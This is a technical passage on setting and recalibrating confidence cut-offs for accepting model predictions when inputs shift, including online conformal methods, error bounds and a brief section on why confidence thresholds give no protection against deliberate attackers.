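Shihab and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama-3 8B after a mixed series of tasks. The table shows how much the share of sets containing the right label fell with each remedy.

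| Remedy | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Keep the old cut-off | 33.1 |
| New cut-off from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One new cut-off from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| New cut-off for each task, 200 examples | 1.8 |
| New cut-off for each task, 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

Recalculating the cut-off for each task with 200 labelled examples solved most of the problem. Ten established methods for preserving accuracy during training still left falls of 22 to 30 points. A team should therefore check the cut-off even when a new model's accuracy is unchanged. For acceptance decisions, 200 examples may be too few, because a strict error target requires many more.

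Changing a prompt can have similar effects. Saeed and colleagues added an answer option that closely resembled an existing one, without changing the right answer. The accuracy of the untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 73% to 59%, while a 4-billion-parameter model's fell only from 91% to 90%. The provider of a hosted model may also change something without telling users. A builder can detect this by regularly sending the same few hundred inputs and comparing the scores.

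If the inputs have changed, recalculating the cut-off on the old validation set does not help. The builder needs labelled examples of the new inputs and can get them from the random samples of accepted and rejected predictions.

When the mix of inputs has changed, the builder can sometimes reuse the old examples by weighting them differently. Rabanser and Papernot recommend this method, called importance weighting. In the earlier example, the model misread 1.6% of the accepted daytime signs and 15% of the accepted night-time signs. If half of the accepted images are now taken at night, the expected error rate rises from 2.8% to 0.5 × 1.6% + 0.5 × 15% = 8.3%. This assumes that the day and night images still resemble those in the validation set, so weighting can't account for snow if the validation set contains none.

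### Changing the cut-off while the system runs

Some systems adjust the cut-off automatically. This can help if they base the adjustment on labelled errors, but it can hide a problem if they base it on the acceptance rate.

Suppose an operator notices that the digit reader's acceptance rate has fallen from 88% to 49%, and software loosens the cut-off until the rate returns to 88%. The outcome would roughly match one of Weiss and Tonella's results, in which a 1% cut-off on the gap between the top two classes accepted 88% of the corrupted digits, and only 82% of those predictions were right. The operator would see a normal acceptance rate while the error rate among accepted predictions had risen from 4% to 18%.

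Loosening the cut-off can still be right. On the corrupted digits, the 10% cut-off rejected many correct predictions, and 4% of the predictions it accepted were wrong. If the system can tolerate a 6% error rate among accepted predictions, labelled examples may show that a slightly looser cut-off is acceptable. A sensible rule is to let software tighten the cut-off automatically but to require fresh labels before anyone loosens it. Tightening sends more work to the fallback, but operators can see the increase.

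*Online selective conformal inference*, by Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), presents a method that moves the cut-off after every accepted prediction. Let *q* be a cut-off for confidence, so that the system accepts predictions with confidence above *q*. Let *r* be the target error rate and *γ* a small step size. Once the right answer is known, the new cut-off is:

**after a wrong prediction: *q* + *γ* × (1 − *r*)**

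**after a right prediction: *q* − *γ* × *r***

With a 10% target, one error raises the cut-off as much as nine correct predictions lower it, so the cut-off stays about level when one accepted prediction in ten is wrong. If confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the steps never grow, the share of errors among the first *N* accepted predictions is at most:

***r* + (1 + *γ*₁) / (*N* × *γ*ₙ)**

where *γ*₁ is the first step size and *γ*ₙ the one used for the *N*-th accepted prediction. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, however they change, which is a remarkably strong property. But it can be very loose. In their classification test, Humbert and colleagues used steps that shrink as *γ* = 0.5 × *j*^(−3/4), where *j* counts the accepted predictions. With a 10% target, the bound is then 40% after 10,000 accepted predictions and still almost 20% after a million. A constant step of 0.05 gives 10.2%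 after 10,000, but the cut-off then keeps jumping by 0.045 after every error and never settles.

The bound also applies to the error rate over all accepted predictions, not just recent ones. A system with 5% errors in its first 9,000 accepted predictions could get half of the next 1,000 wrong and still have an overall error rate of 9.5%. In the researchers' simulation with two overlapping classes, the actual error rate came close to the 10% target. The data did not change during that simulation, so the result doesn't show how quickly the method recovers after a change.

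After a run of errors, the cut-off can rise so high that the system accepts nothing. It then stays there, because only accepted predictions move it. Humbert and colleagues prove that this can happen to any method with this kind of guarantee, and advise restarting with a cut-off based on all the data so far. The method also needs the right answer for every accepted prediction. This is realistic for forecasts of tomorrow's electricity price, which is known a day later, but not for medical images, because a doctor would have to label every accepted image and the system would save little work.

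Saeed and colleagues avoid constantly collecting new labels by preparing cut-offs in advance. Their system has one for each known kind of input and switches to a stricter one when an input looks unfamiliar or a monitor raises an alarm. They set the cut-offs using an exact bound, with a 10% error target and a 10% chance of failure. They then tested them on nine kinds of changed input with three training runs each (27 tests per model). The learned scores combine several signals, including the largest probability, the gap between the two largest probabilities and the number of options.

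| Score and cut-off | Tests above 10% errors, 0.6B model | Tests above 10% errors, 4B model | Acceptance rate, 0.6B / 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, one cut-off | 15 | 5 | 43% / 56% |
| Learned score, one cut-off | 5 | 3 | 38% / 56% |
| Learned score, switching between cut-offs | 4 | 6 | 33% / 60% |
| Learned score, stricter cut-off for every input | 3 | 2 | 33% / 53% |

About three failures in 27 would be unsurprising even if the inputs had not changed, so the learned scores did fairly well. Switching between cut-offs hardly mattered at this target, since a single cut-off from ordinary data failed equally often. Applying the stricter cut-off to every input worked best, but the researchers found this only by analysing the results afterwards and say it needs confirmation. With a 5% target, the switching system rejected nearly everything.

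The largest probability likely did badly on the small model because the tasks had between 2 and 77 options, and a probability of 0.6 means something different with 2 options than with 77. A builder who expects new kinds of task should include the number of options in the score or set a separate cut-off for each task.

Saeed and colleagues guarantee the error rate only for kinds of input that they have labelled examples of. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that nobody can do much better because, without assumptions about how the inputs may change, no method can guarantee a low error rate and still act on every input. Some researchers accept this limit and use unlabelled examples of the new inputs to decide which to reject. Their methods can keep errors low on the new inputs and rejections low on the old ones, but can't guarantee that many of the new ones will be accepted.

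### Inputs from a deliberate attacker

Some inputs change because someone wants the system to make a mistake. Anyone who controls the input can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, so no cut-off on the model's own score protects against an attacker.

Monitoring is also unlikely to reveal an attack that uses only a few inputs. If 10 of 100,000 accepted predictions result from manipulated inputs and the builder checks a random 1,000, the chance of finding at least one is about 10%. The acceptance rate would not visibly change either. A false-alarm budget or an error guarantee based on a validation set gives no assurance against such an attack, since the attacker can choose inputs that don't resemble that set. The bound by Humbert and colleagues covers these inputs, but it limits only the overall share of errors, so it still allows a few harmful ones.

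A builder who expects attacks needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as control over who can submit inputs, an independent source of evidence, or human approval before any action that is hard to undo.
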